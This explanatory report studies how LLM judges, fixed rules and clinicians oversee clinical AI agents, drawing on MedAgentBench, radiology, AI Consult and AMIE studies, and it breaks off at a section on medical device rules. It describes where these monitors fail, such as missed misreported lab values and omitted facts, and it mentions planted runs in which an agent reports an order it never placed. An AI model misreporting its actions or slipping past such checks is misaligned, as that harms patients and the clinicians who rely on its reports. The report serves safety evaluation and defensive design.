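A judge can catch every error by flagging every run as unsafe. When Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a simulated customer support desk, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 correct ones.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied Mohammadi's remedy to clinical agents in November. The study took 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error of eight possible types. Six judges with downloadable weights then graded every run separately. The main measure is paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their correct twins:

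Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct one. Pairs in which it flags both runs or neither add nothing to the score. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0.

On average, the six judges flagged 95% of the runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. But Δ for this error was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct twins.

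To count as correct, a run had to pass both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of rules. Two agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, produced 137 of the correct runs, and Ghafouri scripted the other 56 from the benchmark's solutions. Only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so the study added 15 on replacing potassium or magnesium. Still, 32 of the 34 correct runs with a medication order were scripted. The results for dose errors therefore come mostly from scripted runs, whose logs are tidier than a real agent's.

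### What the judge needs to see

Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges could read. The table shows the six judges' average results when they were instructed to check every step. About three quarters of the planted errors did not change the agent's final answer.

| What the judge saw | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
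| Plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the server's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When both runs in a pair gave the same answer, the judge had identical text for each and no way to distinguish them. When the answers differed, the judge still had nothing to check them against. For example, it could not tell that a reported potassium of 4.1 was wrong without seeing that the server had returned 3.1.

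With the full log, overall discrimination was 0.75. Rewording the judges' instructions changed Δ by no more than 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same. A hospital that wants better verdicts should therefore first make sure its judge receives the server's responses.

#### Why the agent's reasoning did not help

Once the judge has the server's responses, the agent's reasoning adds no new facts about the patient. Showing the judge this reasoning made no overall improvement, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 for misreported values, where the agent fetches one number and reports another. A likely explanation is that the reasoning can repeat the wrong number. For example, if the agent fetches 3.1 but reports 4.1, the judge may read 3.1 once and 4.1 twice, with a fluent explanation around the wrong value. Ghafouri did not test this explanation.

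When the judges had the full log, including the reasoning, misreported values were the hardest type of error to catch. Δ was only 0.45, and most judges missed 18 such errors that could cause at least temporary harm. In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine had explanations that mentioned the conflict between the reported value and the record. The judges apparently did not count a misquoted number as making the run unsafe, although a clinician who reads a low potassium misreported as 4.1 would leave it untreated.

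Mohammadi found a similar weakness in a judge that was otherwise very good at checking steps. It caught every refund of an unauthorised amount, but of four invented promises tested separately in the final reply, it reliably flagged only one. For laboratory values, preventing the error may be easier than detecting it. Software could copy the number from the server's response straight into the reply, so the model never has to retype it.

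### What each checker misses

Ghafouri also ran the benchmark's grader and the stricter rules on the same 416 faulty runs. The table shows the share of errors each method caught.

| Planted error | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg for mEq | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
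| Order (or lack of one) contradicts the test result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it evaluates the answer and the order but does not require the search that should come first. The rules caught all 38 but none of the wrong codes. Together, the rules and a majority of judges caught 97% of the errors without reference answers. For every error type except misreported values, one of the two methods caught every error, so the dozen or so errors that both missed must all be misreported values, about one in five of the 60 errors of that type.

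The 97% figure would probably be lower in a real hospital. Ghafouri designed both the errors and the rules, and several rules match an error type almost exactly. The rules also could not raise a false alarm in this test, because a run had to pass them to count as correct. Ghafouri does not report how often the combination would flag good work.

The rules flagged nine of the 587 ordinary runs, with no planted errors, that the grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never fetched the laboratory result that would justify the decision. An agent loses credit for this kind of shortcut on *CliniCARE-Bench*, even when its verdict is right.

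### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its runs, and Gemma 3 27B judges all of them. It had one of the two highest Δ scores in Ghafouri's study, at 0.81. It caught 85% of faulty runs and flagged about 3% of correct ones (the published results fit 5 of 193, or 2.6%). Over 10,000 runs, that gives:

| | Faulty runs | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 256 |
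| Not flagged | 15 | 9,644 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The share of warnings that are real is

85 / (85 + 256) ≈ 25%

The judge wrongly flags very few correct runs, but three out of four warnings are still false because there are 99 times as many correct runs as faulty ones.

The same judge's warnings become less trustworthy as an agent improves, because a smaller share of the agent's runs are faulty. If 5% of runs are faulty, 63% of the warnings are real. Of the original runs by Ghafouri's two agents, 25% broke at least one rule, and at that rate about 92% of warnings would be real.

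If a clinician takes five minutes to check each warning, the 341 warnings take about 28 hours, or 20 minutes for every real error. Reading all 10,000 runs at the same pace would take more than 800 hours, so the judge still saves a lot of work. But a clinician who finds nothing wrong three times out of four may start to dismiss warnings without checking them.

A more sensitive judge would make this worse. Gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of faulty runs but flagged 14% of correct ones. Over the same 10,000 runs, it would find 11 more errors than Gemma and produce about 1,100 more warnings.

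Five false alarms are also too few to estimate Gemma's rate precisely. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. At 1%, about one in two warnings would be real, and at 6%, about one in eight. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true rate could be as high as 3.6%. By the rule of three, a hospital would need about 600 correct runs with no false alarms to show that a judge's rate is below 0.5%.

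### Facts left out of a note

An agent that summarises a chart or a visit can leave out an allergy without writing anything false. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges detect such omissions. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultation transcripts. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered.

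Their score is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, equivalent to a Δ of zero. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. For a judge that gives a single yes-or-no verdict, the score *s* converts to Ghafouri's scale by Δ = 2*s* − 1. One such judge, told to check both accuracy and completeness, had a Δ of 0.58 on added or altered facts and 0.08 on omissions.

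Ghafouri's judges did flag 95% of skipped laboratory checks, but those tasks were short, and the judges could tell from the request which test the agent needed to look up. A consultation can establish 25 or more important facts, and nothing in the finished note points to a missing one.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one is in the note. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single-prompt version caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Both still missed most omissions and did poorly when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but mentioned in passing elsewhere.

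The ordinary judges ran without extended reasoning, so newer models that use it may do better. Human reviewers are not an easy alternative either. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and roughly the same share of other errors.

A clinical agent could use a more dependable version of this method for coded information. Ordinary software can list the patient's allergies, active drugs and abnormal results from the record, then check each against the summary. This would not help with facts that appear only in free-text notes.

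### How well judges agree with physicians

Published figures for agreement between judges and physicians are often high. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a scoping analysis from 2026, found a median of 83% across 13 studies. Raw agreement can mislead in the same way as a catch rate, though. If 95% of an agent's actions are safe, a judge that approves everything agrees with the physician 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

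κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of zero.

LLM judges can agree closely with physicians when they have explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge and physicians each sorted answers to patients' questions around surgery, using the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of answers, compared with about 53% expected by chance (kappa 0.85).

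Model judges agree less with doctors on the questions that matter most for an agent. In *LLMs as Medical Evaluators Show Correlation With Pediatricians*, Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues had four OpenAI models and three paediatricians grade 51 chatbot answers about hospital protocols. The average correlation with the doctors ranged from 0.25 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.51 for o3-mini. GPT-4 Turbo's grades correlated well with the doctors' on whether an answer was faithful to its source (0.77), but slightly negatively on whether a clinician could act on it (−0.2). The study was small and used old models. Ghafouri summarises the same group's 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* as finding that judges and physicians agreed less on clinical reasoning and safety than on criteria about the text itself.

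Judges also tend to err in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) asked four frontier models whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty, and compared their verdicts with clinicians' on 50 answers. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 and too strict on one, and the other three models also tended to be too lenient. Judges with the same bias can agree and still be wrong. This fits Ghafouri's finding that combining all six judges raised Δ only from 0.81 to about 0.85, because they mostly missed the same errors.

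Medical training does not guarantee a better judge. MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses in Ghafouri's study, while the other five judges caught all nine. It also did badly in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, a German study by Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026). With detailed rules in its prompt, MedGemma found only 13% of the clinically harmful errors that experts had marked in patient letters. The best judge found 90% but raised many false alarms. Pakull and colleagues conclude that such judges can help decide which texts a clinician should review, but should not replace the review.

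### Checking before the record changes

Ghafouri's results come from short tasks in one simulated record system, with a single planted error per run. Real agents can make several related mistakes over dozens of steps. The study graded potential harm by fixed rules that no clinician reviewed. Only 12 of the 416 errors fell in the most serious category, too few to show how reliably judges catch errors that could kill someone.

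*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested live checks on errors that agents made themselves. In October, six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote radiology documentation for synthetic patients. In 43 of the 91 case versions, one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body. Three radiologists decided in advance how serious the typical error in each case would be.

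| Checks before each change to the record | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Plus an LLM judge | 13.2% |

The reduction from rules alone could be due to chance, but the further drop from adding the judge was statistically significant. In one case, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the treating team. The agent, GLM-5.3, correctly recorded this but added that someone had reported a second finding in person. That finding came from an X-ray taken the day before. A rule blocked the entry because it cited a report from another examination. The agent removed the statement, then asked for someone to tell the treating team about the clot.

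The rules may have achieved little because many errors were based on a real source. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of their wrong statements cited it. A rule can check that a cited document exists and is current, but it cannot easily check whether the document is correct.

Between 64% and 68% of the blocks were unnecessary. These were less of a burden than false warnings to a clinician, because the software returned each blocked action to the agent, which could revise it twice. The share of tasks that agents completed correctly did not fall detectably. A hospital could likewise let the agent handle most blocks and send a clinician only those that remain after two revisions. Eminovic and colleagues did not test how much reading that would save.

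*ClinGuard* (2026) proposes letting software that checks actions by fixed rules reduce what the agent may do without approval, as well as decide whether each proposed change may go ahead. Its developers built it on MIMIC-IV records and have not tested it in live care. Reducing an agent's permissions could limit the damage if it keeps making detectable mistakes, but would not help with errors that no rule or judge notices. In the radiology study, about one run in eight still put a serious error into the record with every check switched on.

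## Working with clinicians in real time

Clinicians have to catch the errors that software checks miss. Their chances of doing so depend on when they see the agent's work and what else they are doing. A pharmacist who reads a draft order at a desk is more likely to catch an error than a doctor who gets a warning as the patient is leaving the room.

### Five ways to share the work

A hospital can hand over more or less of the potassium task to an agent.

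| How the agent works | In the potassium example | Who can notice an error | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on request | Reports the latest potassium when a doctor asks | The doctor who asked | Until the doctor acts on the answer |
| Warns in the background | Flags a doctor's potassium order because the patient takes Dyazide | The doctor, if the warning is wrong; probably nobody, if a warning is missing | Usually until the patient leaves |
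| Drafts for signature | Prepares the 40 mEq order | The clinician who signs | As long as treatment can safely wait |
| Acts within limits and reports | Orders the repeat test and tells the doctor | Whoever reads the report | Until someone draws the blood |
| Acts alone | Orders the dose | The pharmacist, the nurse or the patient | Until the patient takes it |

An agent that acts independently can do less harm than one that only answers questions. Ordering an unnecessary potassium test means an extra blood sample for the patient, while wrongly reporting a normal potassium can lead the doctor to leave a low level untreated. An arrangement is safer when somebody is likely to notice a mistake while they can still reverse it.

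Some agents already message patients or book appointments within limits. None of the trials below let an agent order treatment on its own, so they cannot show how safe that would be.

### What a live visit demands

Advice has to arrive before the clinician commits to a plan. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, learned this while developing AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and felt uncomfortable taking them back. Penda instead ran the check each time the clinician finished a section of the record. Heavy use slowed the tool, and engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average response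 time below three seconds.

Searching a whole chart takes longer. Scout, an agent built at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, answers questions about one patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users between September 2025 and August 2026. The median response took 39.9 seconds, and one in ten took more than 153 seconds. Those waits would take up 6% and 23% of an 11-minute visit. Scout is therefore easier to use before a visit than during one.

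Developers can make an agent faster or cheaper by limiting how much of the record it searches, but it may then miss older information. Between May and July 2026, Duke removed Scout's option to search a patient's entire history and offered a two-year window instead. Searches of the entire history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. But in the earlier example of a patient with dementia, a search limited to two years would miss the family doctor's note from ten years before about forgetfulness.

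#### Data that change during a run

AI Consult rereads the notes whenever the clinician leaves an important field, so its advice can reflect new test results. During testing, this caused a loop of warnings. When a clinician dismissed a warning about one section while still typing in the next, the dismissal triggered a check of the unfinished text, which produced another warning. Engineers fixed the loop, but one clinician still complained that the tool kept changing its approach to treatment. An agent that revises its advice should therefore identify the new fact that prompted the change.

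Drafts prepared in advance, by contrast, can be out of date by the time a physician reads them. At Stanford, an agent called MedAgentBrief wrote summaries of patients' hospital stays every night and emailed them to 11 physicians, who could choose whether to use them. TechTarget reports that the ten-week pilot saved a modest amount of time and was associated with less burnout. The agent had all night to work, but a potassium result that came back before morning could be missing from its draft.

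Checks on the agent's evidence also need to happen at the right time. In May 2026, Duke's developers found that part of Scout could fail after it had begun returning evidence, and that Scout would then write an answer without any. Scout had checked for evidence only once, too early to detect the loss. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer.

#### Taking over from the agent

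An agent that cannot finish must hand the case back in a form the clinician can use. For the potassium task, that means reporting the latest result, any orders already placed and the remaining steps. If the agent reports only that the task failed, the clinician would have to reconstruct this information, or might order the same potassium again.

An agent may need to hand a patient back to clinicians in the middle of a conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 114 patients at a Boston clinic who began a text chat with AMIE, Google's conversational system, before an urgent care appointment. Five could not complete the study because the system failed. Two others turned out to need help with pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded, but the clinic had recorded different reasons for their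 visits, so screening patients beforehand could not have prevented these two hand-backs.

Clinicians also need a way to interrupt. A physician watched every AMIE conversation over a video call and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, severe distress caused by the chat, potentially harmful clinical content, or the patient's own request. The physicians stopped none of the 100 completed conversations but spoke up in three, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

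By the rule of three, zero stops in 100 conversations is still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. Having a physician watch each chat also saves no physician time. For an agent that places orders, a stop button must both end the chat and show which orders have already gone through.

### Background warnings in Kenyan clinics

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o and comments on what these officers type. It doesn't search old records or place orders, so it does less than a full clinical agent. Studies of AI Consult are still valuable because they followed thousands of real visits.

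The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically and shows one of three colours. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it but may keep the original decision.

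#### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, using a process equivalent to random assignment. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits; 57 clinicians used AI Consult and 49 worked without it. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results from March 1 onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

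| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The last two columns can be combined to estimate how common errors were. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a reduction of 1/13.9, or 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, then

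original rate = 7.2 / 0.127 ≈ 57%

AI Consult therefore lowered the share of visits with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. This is a useful improvement, but nearly half the visits still had an error by the physicians' standard.

The reviewing physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult encouraged longer notes, and a fuller explanation can make the same treatment look more appropriate. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, another reason to seek independent evidence.

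Patients' own reports showed no clear difference between the groups. About eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

#### No clear benefit in the randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

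Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups drew on the clinics in different proportions. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and only 9% of the controls.

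The clinicians' notes did improve. Reviewers of 2,000 visits approved of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes more often in the AI Consult group. Better notes may eventually lead to better health, but this trial gives little reason to expect a large effect within two weeks. Most patients recovered in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

A 14-day outcome can also miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The child could benefit for years, but a count of treatment failures within two weeks might not include that benefit.

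Reviewers traced no serious adverse event in the trial to AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that it was too small to detect rare severe harms.

### AMIE's drafts under physician review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE whose work is reviewed later by a physician, who then has more time than a clinician facing a patient. AMIE interviewed patients by text but left all individual medical advice to the physician. A second agent screened each reply and removed any such advice. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, which the physician could edit and send, or set aside in favour of a follow-up consultation.

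The test used 60 simulated cases with patient actors. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same rules as AMIE. More experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing whether AMIE or a person had written them.

| Measure | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
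|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Cases where review improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Typing to a patient is slow, so the time saved could be smaller when compared with a spoken visit.

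In the last row of the table, physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, the least encouraging result in the table for anyone who relies on review. Their edits helped more often when a person had written the draft, probably because there was more to correct. If so, reviewers will have fewer chances to help as agents improve, but can still make good work worse.

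The physicians also made useful changes that a score for the diagnosis does not measure, such as adding missing advice on escalating care and removing invented facts. They were using an unfamiliar process, and Vedadi and colleagues say their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

#### Real patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE in a real clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE took the patient's history up to five days before the appointment and discussed possible diagnoses. The treating clinician received a summary and the full conversation. For the 98 patients who attended, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first choice was right 56% of the time.

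Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in the quality of AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses, or in the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Only the researchers saw AMIE's plans, so the study did not test what happens when clinicians act on them.

The study also showed how easily a review step can fail. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's summary or transcript before the appointment. This did little harm because the clinicians examined the patients themselves. A missed review would be far more serious if the hospital were counting on clinicians to catch AMIE's mistakes.

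After 50 conversations, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays, expecting little loss of quality. But a hospital that makes a similar switch is no longer using exactly the system it tested.

### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

Suppose an agent writes 100 draft orders, three of which contain an error, and a reviewer catches 70% of errors. The expected number left is

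3 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.9

Review is worthwhile because it removes about two of the three errors. But if the reviewer has an independent 70% chance of catching each error, the chance of catching all three is only 34%. A hospital that signs 50,000 such drafts a year would still miss about 450 errors.

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and some measured rates are lower. In the study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught roughly 30% of omissions in AI-drafted patient messages. At that rate, about two of the three errors would remain.

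Reviewers can also introduce errors, as they did with AMIE's diagnoses. If a reviewer spoils a share *h* of the 97 correct drafts, the total number of errors becomes 0.9 + 97*h*. This reaches the original three when *h* is about 2.2%, so a reviewer who spoils more than one correct draft in 45 adds more errors than they remove. This count treats all errors as equal, but catching one lethal dose may justify several small mistakes.

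#### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, makes clinicians more likely to miss errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this effect, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. Half received advice without errors, and the rest received advice that in some cases contained serious mistakes planted by the researchers. About 70% of participants consulted the model.

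Patel, who writes the health technology newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other three, the 11.6-point gap would correspond to a drop of about 23 points on the cases with errors.

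These physicians did worse even though they had training and were free to ignore the advice, so those two safeguards are not enough. Since both groups had access to AI, the trial measures the harm from bad advice, not whether physicians do better with AI than without it. The planted mistakes were also much more frequent than a good agent's would be, and written cases lack the warning signs that a doctor might notice in a real patient.

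*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined the first version of Penda's AI Consult in real visits. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so clinicians kept out only about 42%. However, the tool's use also coincided with the complete removal of a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 visits. The tool may have prevented more problems than it caused, although these counts do not show which problems were more serious.

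A smaller audit had been more reassuring. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own team checked 100 outputs during the early use of the same version and found none unsafe. One visit lacked enough information to assess. If 7.8% of visits had harmful advice, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in 99 would be

(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. Either the two groups of reviewers had different ideas of harm, or the tool or the cases had changed. A hospital that relies on its own staff to certify an agent could get a similarly comforting result.

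#### Ignoring good advice

Too many warnings cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians start dismissing them unread. Penda had to raise its threshold for incomplete histories because the tool was issuing too many red alerts. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required bigger changes to clinicians' work than Penda thought practical. Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false warnings when errors are rare, as calculated earlier.

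In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, many clinicians seemed to miss the red alerts or not act on them. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, where AI Consult checked clinicians' notes without showing them the alerts.

An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit that month. AI Consult had issued several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The clinician was meant to review the alerts, but nobody knows whether they saw them, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements and the alerts did not always appear.

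Clinicians can acknowledge an alert without following it. Agweyu and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 red alerts from the randomised trial. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2% (232 visits). The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, at least 484 of them in visits where clinicians had followed some or all of the advice.

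Automation bias and alert fatigue are hard to fix together because reducing one can worsen the other. Urging clinicians to follow more alerts would have helped with most of the advice in the trial, but 4.2% of it was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Urging them to be more sceptical would help them reject bad advice but also lead them to dismiss more good advice.

#### Review time and loss of skill

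Checking advice takes time. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add more than an hour. Longer visits are not inevitable, since the median in the randomised trial was 11 minutes in both groups. This may be partly because the trial used no special incentives to make clinicians follow the advice.

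Reviewing the 100 draft orders at two minutes each would take 200 minutes and catch about two errors, or roughly one for every 95 minutes of work. This may be worth the time if the errors are dangerous, but a reviewer who can go more than an hour without finding a problem will struggle to read every draft as carefully as the first.

Clinicians who rely on an agent for long enough may also lose the skill to check it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern, citing a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after exposure to AI.

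So far, the Penda results do not suggest that clinicians are losing skill. At the start of Korom and colleagues' study, AI Consult's first check was red in 45% of visits by clinicians who could see its warnings. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the rate for clinicians who could not see them stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians with warnings seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that did not trigger warnings. The study lasted less than three months, and clinicians who had the tool kept it throughout. Penda could test for lost skill by hiding the warnings for a few weeks and having physicians examine the care as well as the notes.

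### Designing a better review

These studies mostly tested hurried clinicians with little help, so human review could catch a larger share of errors if it were better designed. Some of the evidence for this is encouraging, but few studies isolate the feature that helps.

Showing the evidence beside each claim is the most obvious improvement. In Scout, a clinician can click a citation to open the note or test result behind a statement. Yeh and colleagues report a randomised trial across seven specialties in which Scout cut the time to complete tasks by 37.6%. The resulting work was more complete and no less accurate by the trial's criteria. A manual check of 187 of Scout's claims found none that were invented, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

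The trial tested Scout as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the citations helped people catch errors. Reviewers can miss errors even when the source is one click away. In April 2026, clinicians testing Scout's discharge summaries found that it sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke solved the problem by having Scout copy medication details word for word and not letting it calculate doses, which is better than asking every reviewer to redo the calculations.

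Clinicians could also record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. They could then compare the two and see disagreements that a ready-made answer might hide. AI Consult already works roughly this way, because it comments on a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician has entered. But its first version also commented on existing notes, and harmful advice still ended up in 67 final records. Writing an answer first may help, but clinicians also need a reason to defend it when the agent fluently explains a different one.

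#### Spending time where the risk is

Reviewers could give more time to the drafts most likely to contain serious errors. AI Consult's colours show that software can do some of this sorting. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour for treatment with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|
| Red | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 54.0% |
| Green | 33.6% |

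The order is right, but a third of the green visits still had an error. A clinician who takes the green tick as approval would miss all of those errors.

How much sorting helps depends on how well it works. Return to the 100 draft orders and the 200 minutes of review. Suppose software marks 20 drafts as risky, and these contain two of the three errors. The reviewer spends six minutes on each risky draft and catches 90% of the errors there, then spends one minute on each of the others and catches 50%. The expected number caught is

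2 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.50 = 2.3

compared with 2.1 when every draft gets two minutes. If the risky group contains only one of the errors, the number falls to 1.9, which is worse than not sorting at all. The catch rates are invented, but they show why a hospital should test its sorting before letting reviewers skim the rest.

Penda saw a larger improvement after working with its clinicians. Respected colleagues explained the tool and coached others, and managers showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. After these changes and the technical repairs, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda made the changes at around the same time, so it is unclear how much of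 the improvement came from coaching and how much from a more reliable tool.

More trials in live records are under way or planned. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces this study, which Google is working on with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day trial that randomises 284 outpatient physicians to use Epic's chart summaries or work as usual. Its main measure is how demanding the physicians find their work, which cannot show whether the summaries leave out important facts.

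## Approval, responsibility and monitoring in use

A hospital that buys an agent before the results of those trials are available has little outside evidence about it. In the United States, whether a regulator has checked the software first depends largely on how the agent and clinicians divide the work.

### When an agent counts as a medical device

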